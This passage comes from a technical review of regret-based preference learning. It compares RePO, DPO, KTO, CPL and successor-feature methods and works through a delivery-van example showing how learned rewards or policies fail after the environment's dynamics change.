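Comparing unfinished answers raises the same issue within a single response. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats each reasoning step as an action, and the prompt plus the reasoning so far as the state. Two unfinished answers are then in different states, so their state values no longer cancel. Kim and colleagues define regret as V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a), where μ is the model that wrote the answer. This is Cho and colleagues' definition, except that all values include a penalty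 for moving away from a reference model, so α log(π*/π_ref) replaces α log π*. Their method, RePO, estimates the future divergence by using the rest of the recorded answer as a single sample of how μ would continue.

RePO did better than DPO in most tests. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, RePO won 36.6% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, while DPO won 23.9%. KTO, a method based on how people weigh gains and losses, won 34.7%, and it beat RePO by 30.4% to 27.1% on Arena-Hard, another test of general helpfulness. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.5% with RePO, 67.4% with KTO and 56.7% with DPO. However, another table in the paper lists 63.7% for DPO on what appears to be the same test, which would reduce RePO's lead over DPO from nine points to two.

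The mathematics labels came from checking final answers, and the helpfulness data were synthetic. The results therefore suggest that the training objective is useful, but they are weak evidence that people judge reasoning by regret.

### What each route gives back

| Route | What it assumes | What it computes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features (Algorithm 1) | Regret-based choices, a linear reward and a good policy set | Planning for each stored policy, then dot products | Reward weights |
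| Direct advantage learning | Regret-based choices | Supervised learning of step scores | An advantage function |
| CPL | Regret-based choices with an entropy bonus | Supervised learning of a policy | A policy |
| Cho and colleagues; Kim and colleagues | Choices that also depend on the behaviour policy | Supervised learning, plus an estimate of future divergence | A policy |

Hejna and colleagues call the successor-feature approach brittle because the reward keeps changing during training, and unsuited to anything beyond simple grids because it needs a correct linear or tabular reward. Nothing in the experiments so far contradicts this. Knox and colleagues give the usual argument for learning an explicit reward anyway, which is that it still applies when the environment changes.

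Suppose the van's coin price is 5 and roadworks raise the fuel used on each road out of B to 12 units. The best trip through B is now worth −13 + 10 = −3, so the van should take the direct route, which is worth −1. A program with the weights (−1, 5) can find this by planning again. A stored advantage function still gives the detour 0 and the direct route −6, so a van that follows it takes the detour. A policy learned by CPL would make the same mistake.

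It is tempting to recover a reward from the policy and plan with that. Cho and colleagues prove that a policy π* is optimal, with the entropy bonus, for exactly the rewards of the form

r(s, a) = α log π*(a|s) + β(s) − γE[β(s′)]

where β can be any function of the state. CPL therefore does return a reward, or rather an infinite family of them. They all lead to the same policy in the original environment, but they can disagree once the transitions change. Setting β to zero gives the old advantage function, which would send the van on the detour again. Setting it to V* gives the true reward, but V* is what CPL avoided computing.

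The same result exposes a weakness in the case for successor features. Adding γβ(s′) − β(s) to a reward leaves every regret unchanged, so even unlimited regret-based preferences can't distinguish the true reward from these altered versions. Restricting the reward to a few features can rule the altered versions out. In the van example, with γ = 1, weights on fuel and coins can't express the change produced by any non-zero β, so the preferences can identify the right coin price. One-hot features can express every such change, so with them Algorithm 1 could return an explicit table of rewards that fits the preferences perfectly and still fails after the roadworks. The linearity assumption, usually seen as the method's main limitation, therefore makes a reusable reward possible, but only with the right features.

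The evidence for reusing a learned reward in new environments is limited. Knox and colleagues' regret-based rewards were not significantly better than partial-return rewards on new delivery maps. Policies can also work across some variation in the environment. Hejna and colleagues varied the goal and the arm's starting position in their robot tasks and let the policy observe the goal, so it could adapt to changes of a kind it had seen in training. None of these papers compares a successor-feature reward with a CPL policy after a change in dynamics.

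*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. It keeps a linear reward and fits the task vector z of forward-backward representations to preferences. But it scores each segment with a vector that stays fixed when the optimal policy changes. The method is simpler because it doesn't use regret.
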